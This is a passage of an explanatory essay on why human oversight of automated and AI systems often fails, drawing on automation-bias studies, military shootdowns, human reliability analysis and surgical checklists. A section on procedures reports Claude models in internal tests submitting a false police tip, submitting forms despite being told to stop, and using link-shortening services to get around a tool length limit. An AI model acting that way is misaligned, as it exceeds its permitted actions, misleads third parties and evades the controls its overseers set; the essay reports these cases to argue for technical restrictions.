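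The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without one missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aid also made six wrong recommendations, which the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none.

The students with the aid estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, and still followed most of its bad recommendations, so general distrust did not protect them. The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. Removing the aid because of its biasing effect would therefore have reduced the number of correct responses, though it could still be the right choice if the errors the aid causes do more harm than the ones it prevents.

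Qazi, Ali and colleagues found a similar problem among doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). In their randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors trained in AI worked through six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. The trial compared bad advice only with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have scored without any. It suggests, though, that people who have had at least this kind of training in AI can still be misled by its mistakes.

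Programmers who use AI agents face the same problem many times a day. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve requests without checking them, though it is often taken as proof. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be more useful.

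Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening. That may be sensible for work they can reverse, but users made this change individually, and their employers may not have decided on it or even noticed.

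### Missing what rarely appears

A good AI system makes few dangerous mistakes, which makes each of them harder to find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose about fourfold when the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%. People could look for as long as they liked, so this effect is different from the fading attention of a radar observer. Some misses in such tasks are hasty key presses, which people often correct if they can take back their last answer.

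Experts can also miss rare problems in their real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread these over nine months to keep cancers rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images contained cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

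Cancer was not equally common in the two settings, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The rarity of cancer is a convincing explanation, though the size of the effect could well differ elsewhere.

People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who catches an AI system's common errors may therefore still miss the unusual one that causes a disaster.

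### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that an experienced worker who spends years monitoring a machine may become an inexperienced one. Evidence from medicine now suggests that some skill could be lost much sooner. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after.

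The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced. The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have lost a habit of searching that they could quickly recover. Either loss would be a safety problem if the AI failed without warning.

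A supervisor who has to take over from the system needs regular practice working without it. Unless the organisation pays for a simulator, that practice involves real patients or passengers, who lose the benefit of the system while it lasts.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two US Patriot air defence units each shot down a friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, and both crew members died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot died. Patriot is much older and simpler automation than today's AI, but the case is valuable because official investigators examined how crews supervised the system.

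According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot unit's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not get a wider picture of the airspace from other units. They believed they were under attack, and they had about one minute to decide.

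The four indicators show how weak the crew's position was. The delay was a minute, the screen presented a friendly aircraft as a missile, and nobody could reverse the strike once the target was destroyed. Attention was probably the only one of the four that was adequate. A second person looking at the same screen would have had the same wrong information.

Training made matters worse. The ministry found that it had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The ministry also judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting might have saved the aircraft, but a crew that waited when facing a real missile could have been killed.

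*Patriot System Performance* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties with some 60 Patriot units in the region. At that scale, even a very low rate of misidentification could kill friendly crews. The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Those changes were essential because, without better information, more control would only have made the crew more responsible for the same mistake.

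### The Minab strike of 2026

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its causes remain unresolved, but press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) says that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

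The companies' statements do not settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). Both companies have an interest in the answer. The Pentagon had released no official findings by 26 November 2026.

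A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams may have worked at once or staff may have chosen many of the targets beforehand. Amodei's point about the final decision describes the supervisor's role, but not whether the supervisor had the time, information and authority to perform it. If the records were out of date, a careful officer could have checked the target against them and still approved the strike. Investigators would need to find out how old the information was, whether the display made its age clear, who raised the warnings, and what happened to anyone who refused a target.

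### What the remedies achieve

Johnsen and Park rank remedies by the hierarchy of controls, a safety convention that puts removing a hazard above engineering changes such as better alarms, and those above training and procedures. By that ranking, the best remedy for an impossible supervising job is to make the job unnecessary. For example, a car could wait beside every stopped school bus until the stop arms fold, whatever a remote worker tells it. If the job must remain, the evidence for the usual remedies is mixed.

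**Breaks and rotation** have good laboratory support. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline in people's vigilance, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Rotating staff between watching and other work is cheap, and there is little reason not to do it if the person taking over gets time to understand the situation.

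**Training** helps less than most organisations hope. In a further experiment, published by Skitka's group in 2000, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. Pairs of operators did no better than individuals. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had more success by letting trainees experience the aid's failures, which made them check it more thoroughly, although some still followed it when it was wrong. Practice with realistic failures is therefore better training than a lecture about bias.

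**Planted test cases** are the most promising way to help people notice rare dangers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts by Wolfe's group to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forced slowing. Only inserting bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave 102 students 250 ordinary images to search and 50 extra ones with feedback. The extra images came in a single block for 52 students and were scattered among the ordinary ones for the other 50. Both groups missed fewer real targets than they did without the extra images, with almost no increase in false alarms.

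The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Becker and colleagues think planted cases work by making the target seem more common, which would explain why people improve only on what they have recently seen. An organisation can only plant examples of failures it has thought of, but it most needs people to notice unexpected ones. Real targets also appeared in 10% of the experiment's images, far more often than most serious AI errors occur. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no more effective than a second reader. Airports already use planted cases, mainly to train and monitor baggage screeners, and that use seems justified even if the direct benefit is small.

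Better displays help when the danger is hard to see. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better when the signals are stronger, last longer, or can be seen and heard at the same time. *Errors in visual search* found that a simple intervention reduced some misses of low-contrast targets, but that misses of clearly visible ones were almost completely random and hard to reduce without more time and attention. Adding information to the screen does not always help. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* used an eye tracker to tell people which parts of an image they had not yet examined, but they did not search any better.

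**Forced delay** has failed in searches for rare targets, where people can spend the extra seconds without searching better. Results are better for decisions made with AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made some of their 199 participants wait for the AI's recommendation, request it, or make a decision before seeing it. These participants relied less on wrong advice than those who received the advice with a simple explanation, though they liked these designs least. The main result pools the three designs, so it does not show that waiting alone helps. Requiring supervisors to record a judgement before seeing the AI's seems the better choice, because it gives them something to do during the delay.

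### The law, and the case against relying on it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design has to enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
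- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

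These duties were due to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They also moved the date for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so it would not govern a Patriot unit or Maven in that role.

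Article 14 addresses many of the right issues, but its clause on automation bias looks weak because Skitka's students knew well that their aid made mistakes. Under a lenient reading, a provider could satisfy the clause with a warning in the manual, and the experiments give little reason to expect such a warning to work.

The legal scholar Ben Green raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because promising a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty system, and the person overseeing it takes the blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both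 to public review.

Defenders of human oversight accept much of the evidence against it, but argue that most failed oversight was badly designed and that better design could rescue a good deal of it. Johnsen and Park want "meaningful human control", which obliges the organisation to design the system, staffing and working conditions around what people can do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out what a supervisor needs, including the power to change the outcome and adequate knowledge of the situation.

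Green is more persuasive about oversight as organisations usually practise it, where a policy names a person and nobody tests whether that person can do the job. The defenders are right that results depend on design, since monitoring was very efficient in the 1993 experiment when people had nothing else to do. The two sides disagree less once an organisation has to show that its supervisor can do the job. It could plant wrong outputs in realistic shifts, at close to the rate it expects in service, and count how many the supervisor catches. Such a test takes time, and Evans and colleagues needed nine months to plant 100 cases because planting them faster would have made cancer noticeably more common than it is.

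## Estimating how often a human check will fail

An organisation often has to choose the staffing and screens for a supervisor's job before it can test a supervisor with planted errors. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating in advance how often people will fail. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear power plants, to help calculate how likely a serious accident is. Its basic quantity is the *human error probability*, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion.

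The analyst breaks a task into steps, assigns each step a human error probability, adjusts it for the working conditions, and combines the results. For example, a remote worker at the invented robotaxi company must judge from a camera image whether the road is clear and then press the right button. If the judgement fails 2% of the time and the button press 0.1%, the whole task fails about 2.1% of the time, unless the worker can notice a slip and undo it.

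### Base rates and conditions in SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simpler methods. Gertman and colleagues wrote its 2005 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts from a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines diagnosis as any thinking the task requires, even just deciding to act, and action as a step such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

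The analyst then rates eight *performance shaping factors*, which are conditions that make an error more or less likely. Each rating has a multiplier, and normal conditions have a multiplier of 1. These are the manual's ranges for diagnosis:

| Factor | Best to worst multiplier | Example at a remote-assistance desk |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10 | Seconds before the car must move |
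| Stress | 1 to 5 | Alarms, noise, fear of causing a crash |
| Complexity | 0.1 to 5 | A junction with police, cyclists and a bus |
| Experience and training | 0.5 to 10 | A worker new to school buses |
| Procedures | 0.5 to 50 | No instruction for an unclear picture |
| Ergonomics | 0.5 to 50 | A frozen image that looks live |
| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5 | The last hour of a night shift |
| Work processes | 0.8 to 2 | A poor handover between shifts |

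If there is not enough time to do the task at all, or the person is unfit to do it, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1.

Simple multiplication can produce impossible results. Suppose a worker has barely enough time (×10), a poor display (×10) and a moderately complex scene (×2). The multipliers come to 200, and 200 × 0.01 gives a probability of 2. The manual therefore provides a correction, in which N is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers:

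P = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

For this worker, P = 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The manual applies the correction only when three or more factors are worse than normal. If the scene were simple, only two factors would be worse than normal, M would be 100, and the uncorrected estimate would be 1. The estimated probability of failure would therefore rise from 0.67 to 1 even though the scene was easier. Applying the correction in every case avoids this and gives 0.50 for the simple scene.

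The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst rates each factor. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice, for example by marking down the available time only because the scene is complex and then marking down complexity as well. They also tell analysts to treat a factor as normal when they lack the information to judge it. This can make an unfamiliar job look safer than it is, and supervising a new AI system is usually unfamiliar work.

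### Dependence between two checkers

A common response to a high error rate is to add a second checker. If each of two people misses 10% of dangers, multiplying the rates suggests that together they miss only 1%. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* treats this kind of calculation as a widespread misconception. The calculation is correct only if the two people's misses are unrelated. Two workers who look at the same blurred picture after the same training will tend to miss the same child in it.

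*Dependence* is the degree to which one person's error makes a second person's error more likely. The usual way to calculate it comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983. The handbook sets out a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). If N is the second person's ordinary error probability, the chance that this person fails when the first has already failed is:

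- **Zero dependence:** N
- **Low dependence:** (1 + 19N) / 20
- **Moderate dependence:** (1 + 6N) / 7
- **High dependence:** (1 + N) / 2
- **Complete dependence:** 1

Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, which gets a weight of 0%, 5%, about 14%, 50% or 100%. The analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time.

Nobody has documented where the weights came from. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park have started to replace them using the errors of student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor. In eight pairs of actions, the estimated weight ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate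 rests on one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed, so the individual values are very uncertain.

One of their preliminary findings could still help a designer. The weight was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display. The pairs were successive actions in one procedure, not two people checking the same thing, but it seems sensible to give a second checker a different view of the scene.

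### A worked calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A remote-assistance desk answers 2,000 prompts a day, and 1% of them, or 20, are hazardous, meaning that "proceed" is the wrong answer. Workers get 2% of those wrong. (SPAR-H gives almost the same rate, 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 = 0.021, for a moderately complex scene in otherwise normal conditions.) On average, 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 errors a day get through, or about 146 a year.

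The company considers having a second worker check every "proceed". The third column below shows the result if that worker also has an ordinary error rate of 2%.

| Dependence | Chance of repeating the error | Errors a day at 2% | Errors a day at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second checker | – | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Zero | 2% | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| Low | 6.9% | 0.028 | 0.202 |
| Moderate | 16% | 0.064 | 0.338 |
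| High | 51% | 0.204 | 0.864 |
| Complete | 100% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The company would pay the same wages for any of the three checkers, but an independent checker would let through one error every four months, a moderately dependent one every 16 days, and a highly dependent one every five days.

The last column allows for the rarity of hazards. Suppose the company measured its 2% in a training exercise where half the prompts were hazardous. If rarity raised the miss rate fourfold on the job, as in the luggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, workers would miss 8% of hazards, and 1.6 errors a day would get through without a second checker. With an independent checker, errors would rise sixteenfold, from 0.008 to 0.128 a day, because both people would be four times as likely to miss a hazard.

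Even this estimate may be too optimistic. The second worker sees only prompts that the first has judged safe, so if the first misses 8% of hazards, only about one in 1,240 of those prompts is hazardous. That rarity makes hazards harder for the second worker to catch than for the first, and the THERP formulas don't account for it. The company could mix planted hazards into the second worker's queue, or have both workers answer before either sees the other's reply.

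### Tests against nuclear plant crews

Two large studies have compared the predictions of such methods with how trained crews performed. In the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 licensed crews handled emergencies in a research simulator at Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how often the crews would fail. One task was to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. When the radiation readings that help to locate the leak had also failed, seven of the 14 crews did not manage it.

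Predictions for a typical task in the ruptured-tube scenarios differed by a factor of about 100, even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest. In scenarios where the plant lost its feedwater, the factor was about 10. Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, where a good warning would have been most valuable. No method was consistently cautious, so an organisation cannot pick one and treat its results as a safe upper limit on the chance of failure.

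Two teams used SPAR-H and disagreed, partly because they classified tasks and conditions differently. One team classed most of the tasks as action without diagnosis, which cut its base error rate tenfold, and it underestimated the difficult tasks. It also rated misleading instruments under complexity, where the largest multiplier is 5, while the other team rated them under ergonomics, where it is 50. The first team could cite the manual for both choices. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless they can justify leaving one out, which should remove at least the disagreement over diagnosis.

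The study also casts some doubt on the dependence formulas. In the harder feedwater scenario, seven of 10 crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. Most analysts used THERP's approach and expected this failure to make the next one much more likely, but all seven crews started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. If high dependence had applied, with a failure rate of at least 50%, the chance of all seven succeeding would have been less than 1%. With moderate dependence, it would have been about one in three. The NRC suggests that new information can offset the effect of an earlier mistake. A second checker who sees a fresh image a few seconds later might benefit in the same way, but one who sees the original image would not.

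A follow-up by the NRC at a US plant gave more encouraging results. Nine teams of analysts visited the plant, interviewed its trainers and predicted how four crews would perform on four tasks. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that all four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Most methods ranked the tasks by difficulty correctly or nearly correctly. Teams that used the same method usually came within a factor of 10 of each other, although SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods.

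Many teams still underestimated the task that every crew failed. Some teams reached the same number for different reasons, which makes it harder to know what to repair. Liao and colleagues think the improvement may have come from experience with the earlier study, familiarity with American crews, or the visit. They cannot separate these explanations, but a visit is cheap, and an analyst who has never watched a remote-assistance desk at work will have trouble rating its conditions.

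Neither study could test small probabilities well. When none of 14 crews fails, the NRC's 90% interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.01% to 13%, so two predictions that differ a thousandfold could both fit that result. The results support using these methods to tell hard tasks from easy ones, especially after a visit, but not relying on the difference between an estimate of 1% and one of 3%.

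The NRC concluded that the methods lack robustness but are not basically invalid. It still uses human reliability analysis, and includes it in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), its handbook for assessing incidents at plants. It also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the way a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, adjusts error probabilities for working conditions, so how to combine such factors remains an open question.

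### Data on people who supervise AI

SPAR-H's base error rates describe trained nuclear crews. None of its eight factors directly covers how reliable an automated adviser has been or how rarely it needs correcting, though both can matter a great deal. Its base error rate for diagnosis is 1%, whereas Skitka's students missed 41% of unannounced events and the radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers while at work.

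Both rates are specific to their tasks, so it would be a mistake to use either in a calculation about robotaxis or coding agents. Companies whose staff supervise these systems should have better figures, but outsiders cannot see them.

*AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from the British consultancy Human Reliability, proposes additional factors for work with AI, including how often the system needs a person to act, whether people can understand what it is doing, and how difficult it is to take over. The list is reasonable, but the article gives no multipliers, so an analyst who wanted to add these factors to SPAR-H would have to guess the multipliers.

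### Measuring the rate at one desk

An organisation with a working desk can replace the borrowed base rate with its own. Checking a random sample of answers is inefficient when errors are rare. In the example, 1,000 randomly chosen "proceed" answers would contain about 0.2 errors. Planted hazards, for which the organisation already knows the right answer, give far more information for the same effort.

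The planted cases have to look like ordinary prompts and arrive through the ordinary queue, and the software must not pass the answers to a real car. They also have to be rare. Adding 300 to one day's work would raise the share of hazardous prompts from 1% to 14%, but adding five a day for 60 days would raise it only to about 1.25%.

Suppose workers miss six of the 300. The measured rate is 2%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With 20 real hazards a day, that is between 0.15 and 0.86 misses a day, and the company should plan for the upper figure. If the workers missed none, the true rate could still be about 1%. With no misses in n cases, the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted cases without a miss.

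The calculation treats every case as a separate trial. If one tired worker produced five of the six misses, or five involved the same kind of parked van, the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. The company should break the misses down by worker, shift and type of hazard. It should also count false alarms, because a worker could avoid every miss by always answering "stay stopped".

The same test can measure dependence if both checkers receive the planted cases. In Yang and Park's formula, the weight is (c − N) / (1 − N), where c is the share of the first person's misses that the second person also misses. Suppose that in a longer trial the first worker misses 12 hazards and the second misses three of those. Then c is 25% and, with N at 2%, the weight is about 23%, which falls between moderate and high dependence. But the 95% interval for three out of 12 runs from about 5% to 57%, wide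 enough to include all three intermediate levels. Measuring dependence precisely takes much more data than measuring one person's error rate, because only the cases the first person misses can be used.

### The case against error probabilities

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed CREAM, one of the methods in the international study, and later became a prominent critic of the field. He argues that people constantly adjust their work to the conditions, and that the same adjustments produce both success and failure. On this view, a person does not have an error rate the way a valve has a failure rate, and an analyst should start with the context rather than adjust a base rate for it afterwards. Sidney Dekker, who researches human factors and accidents, objects to counting errors at all. He regards "human error" as a label that people attach to an action once they know how it turned out,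 so a count of errors partly measures the judgement of the person counting.

Human Reliability's article describes intensive care nurses who sometimes gave a drug without a prescription when it was urgent and no doctor was available. This broke the hospital's rules, but for a low-risk drug that the patient was already receiving, waiting could be more dangerous than giving it. An analyst who worked from the rules would count each case as a failure. The nurses were also reluctant to tell management about the practice, so an official record of errors would probably have missed it.

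Dekker's objection has less force against planted cases, because the company decides what counts as a miss before anyone answers. Hollnagel's objection is harder to answer, because a rate of 2% applies to a particular screen, workload and mix of hazards. The rate may change when management tightens the target for handling time or the software team changes a question, so an organisation that uses it has to measure it again after such changes.

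Defenders reply that the numbers are useful for comparing designs even when their absolute values are poor. This is close to one of the original aims, since the second purpose stated in Sandia National Laboratories' handbook is to help users recognise equipment, practices and procedures that are likely to cause errors. The benchmarking studies only partly support this defence, because many teams in the international study ranked tasks wrongly, although the US teams did better.

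Suppose a better display at the invented desk would halve the miss rate from 2% to 1%, cutting errors from 0.4 a day to 0.2. A highly dependent second checker would achieve almost exactly the same reduction, but the display would probably cost less over several years. If the checker were only moderately dependent, errors would fall to 0.064 a day and the checker would be the better choice. The company does not know how dependent the checker would be, but it now knows that this affects its decision, and it can run a trial before it hires anyone permanently. A rough calculation is useful for comparing options in this way, but it is a poor basis for assuring a regulator that the desk will miss fewer than one hazard in 1,000.

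## Writing procedures and controlling changes

Rewording a single question at a remote-assistance desk can make both the measured error rate and the training out of date. The company therefore needs written procedures that fit the work, and rules about who may change the system and what they must check first.

### What a procedure should contain

An SOP for an AI system should cover at least seven things. The examples in the table are for the invented robotaxi company and cover a car's request to pass a stopped school bus.

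| Part | What it has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm to prevent or the result to achieve | Keep cars from passing a bus while children board or leave |
| Preconditions | What somebody must verify before starting, and how | At the start of each shift, the supervisor sends an outdated test image and confirms that the software rejects "proceed" |
| Steps | Who does what, in what order | The worker finds the stop arms, looks along both kerbs, then answers |
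| Limits | What nobody may do, and which cases the procedure doesn't cover | Never send "proceed" while a stop arm is out. Pass any scene with a police officer directing traffic to the supervisor |
| Stop conditions | Visible signs that end the task | If the image freezes or a stop arm is out of view, send "stay stopped" and call the supervisor |
| Owner | A named person who can change the procedure | The manager of the desk |
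| Review date | A date, and the events that bring it forward | 1 March, or earlier if the question changes or a car passes a bus |

A usable precondition includes a test for someone to carry out and an instruction for what to do if the test fails. "The camera link is live" includes neither, so a worker can read it and move on without checking the link. A stop condition such as "stop if the scene looks unsafe" has a similar weakness, because it leaves a hurried worker to decide what "unsafe" means.

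The procedure also has to agree with the company's other demands on its staff. *People are the weak link in the system* (Barshi, 2023), a NASA talk that argues against its title, describes four connected layers in any organisation: philosophy, policies, procedures and practice. Suppose the robotaxi company says that safety comes first and sets a target of 12 seconds per answer, but writes a procedure that takes 20. Most workers will probably learn to answer in 12. Whoever writes the procedure should time somebody following it during a busy hour.

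A new procedure needs testing as much as new software does. In one aviation project that Barshi presents, researchers counted problems per flight under the old procedures, then had test crews try the new ones and counted again in the first and third weeks. They repeated the count with ordinary crews after four and eight months. The later counts matter because people often follow an instruction closely while it is new and somebody is watching.

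### Checklist, script or technical lock

A checklist reminds trained people of steps they know but may skip. It works best when it is short and there is a natural pause to read it, such as a shift handover. A detailed script is better for a rare or unfamiliar job in which the order matters, such as restarting a fleet after a power failure. A script takes longer to follow, and experienced staff tend to abandon it if they have to use it every day.

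A technical lock makes an action impossible until a condition is met. It is the best choice when a mistake would be severe or irreversible and a machine can test the condition reliably. Barshi recommends making the right action easy, the wrong one difficult and the catastrophic one extremely difficult, if not impossible. Written instructions can help with the first two, but only a lock can do much to make a catastrophic action that difficult.

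Instructions to an AI agent, like instructions to staff, can omit something important or not be followed. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. In another evaluation, the instructions told the model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page.

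Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, replacing an instruction with a technical restriction. Adding forms to the list of forbidden actions would still have left gaps in the list.

Locks have weaknesses too. Several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had put on some of their tools. A lock can also block a legitimate action, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus that has broken down with its stop arms out. A supervisor then needs a way to override the lock and record the reason. Someone should count the overrides, because a lock that staff override every day restrains them no more than a written instruction would.

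### The evidence from surgery

The best-known evidence on checklists comes from operating theatres. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports on eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Staff went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient left the room. Deaths fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients before the change to 0.8% of about 4,000 after it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

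In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues found almost no change in deaths or complications after hospitals adopted a checklist. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both differences. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

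The earlier study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements, or the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching, may explain part of its result. But its hospitals had also worked harder at the change. Local teams trained the staff, and the share of patients who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but researchers did not observe what staff did with it.

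Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued that many Ontario teams had probably ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. That is plausible, though a defender of checklists could use the same argument to dismiss any disappointing result. A Norwegian trial published by Haugen and colleagues in 2015 gives Leape's explanation some support. Surgical units at two hospitals introduced the list in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A checklist can evidently reduce harm when staff use it properly, but requiring one may achieve very little. An organisation that relies on a checklist for its AI system should therefore watch a sample of people using it rather than treat completed forms as evidence that they did the checks.

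### Written work and actual work

Even a good procedure leaves things out. Barshi contrasts the traditional assumption that procedures are complete and correct with the view that people always have to interpret and adapt them. He illustrates the value of adaptation with figures for 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016. There were 388 accidents, and if human error contributed to 80% of them, it contributed to about 310. Pilots dealt with malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights, or roughly 49 million.

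The second figure shows how much of pilots' work accident files leave out, but it is not a count of the accidents they prevented, since many of those malfunctions must have been minor. A procedure writer who reads only about failures may forbid the adjustments that keep the system running.

Adjustments can also become dangerous, as Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, showed in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and a radar aircraft was overhead to control the airspace. Its crew had been in contact with the helicopters earlier that morning.

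The written orders would probably have prevented the shootdown if everybody had followed them. They barred aircraft from the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it, but the helicopters routinely went in earlier. The F-15 pilots believed they were the first to enter that day. Aircraft were also supposed to change their identification code and radio frequency at the zone's border, but the helicopter crews kept the same code and stayed on the outside frequency, a habit the controllers accepted. When the F-15s checked the helicopters electronically, they didn't get the expected reply, and the two groups of pilots could not hear each other. The F-15 pilots then flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

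Snook called the process behind this *practical drift*, in which what people do slowly moves away from the written procedure. Over three years, each group had adapted the rules to its own work. The shortcuts caused no trouble while the groups rarely depended on each other. On 14 April they suddenly had to depend on each other, and each group acted as though the others were still following the written orders.

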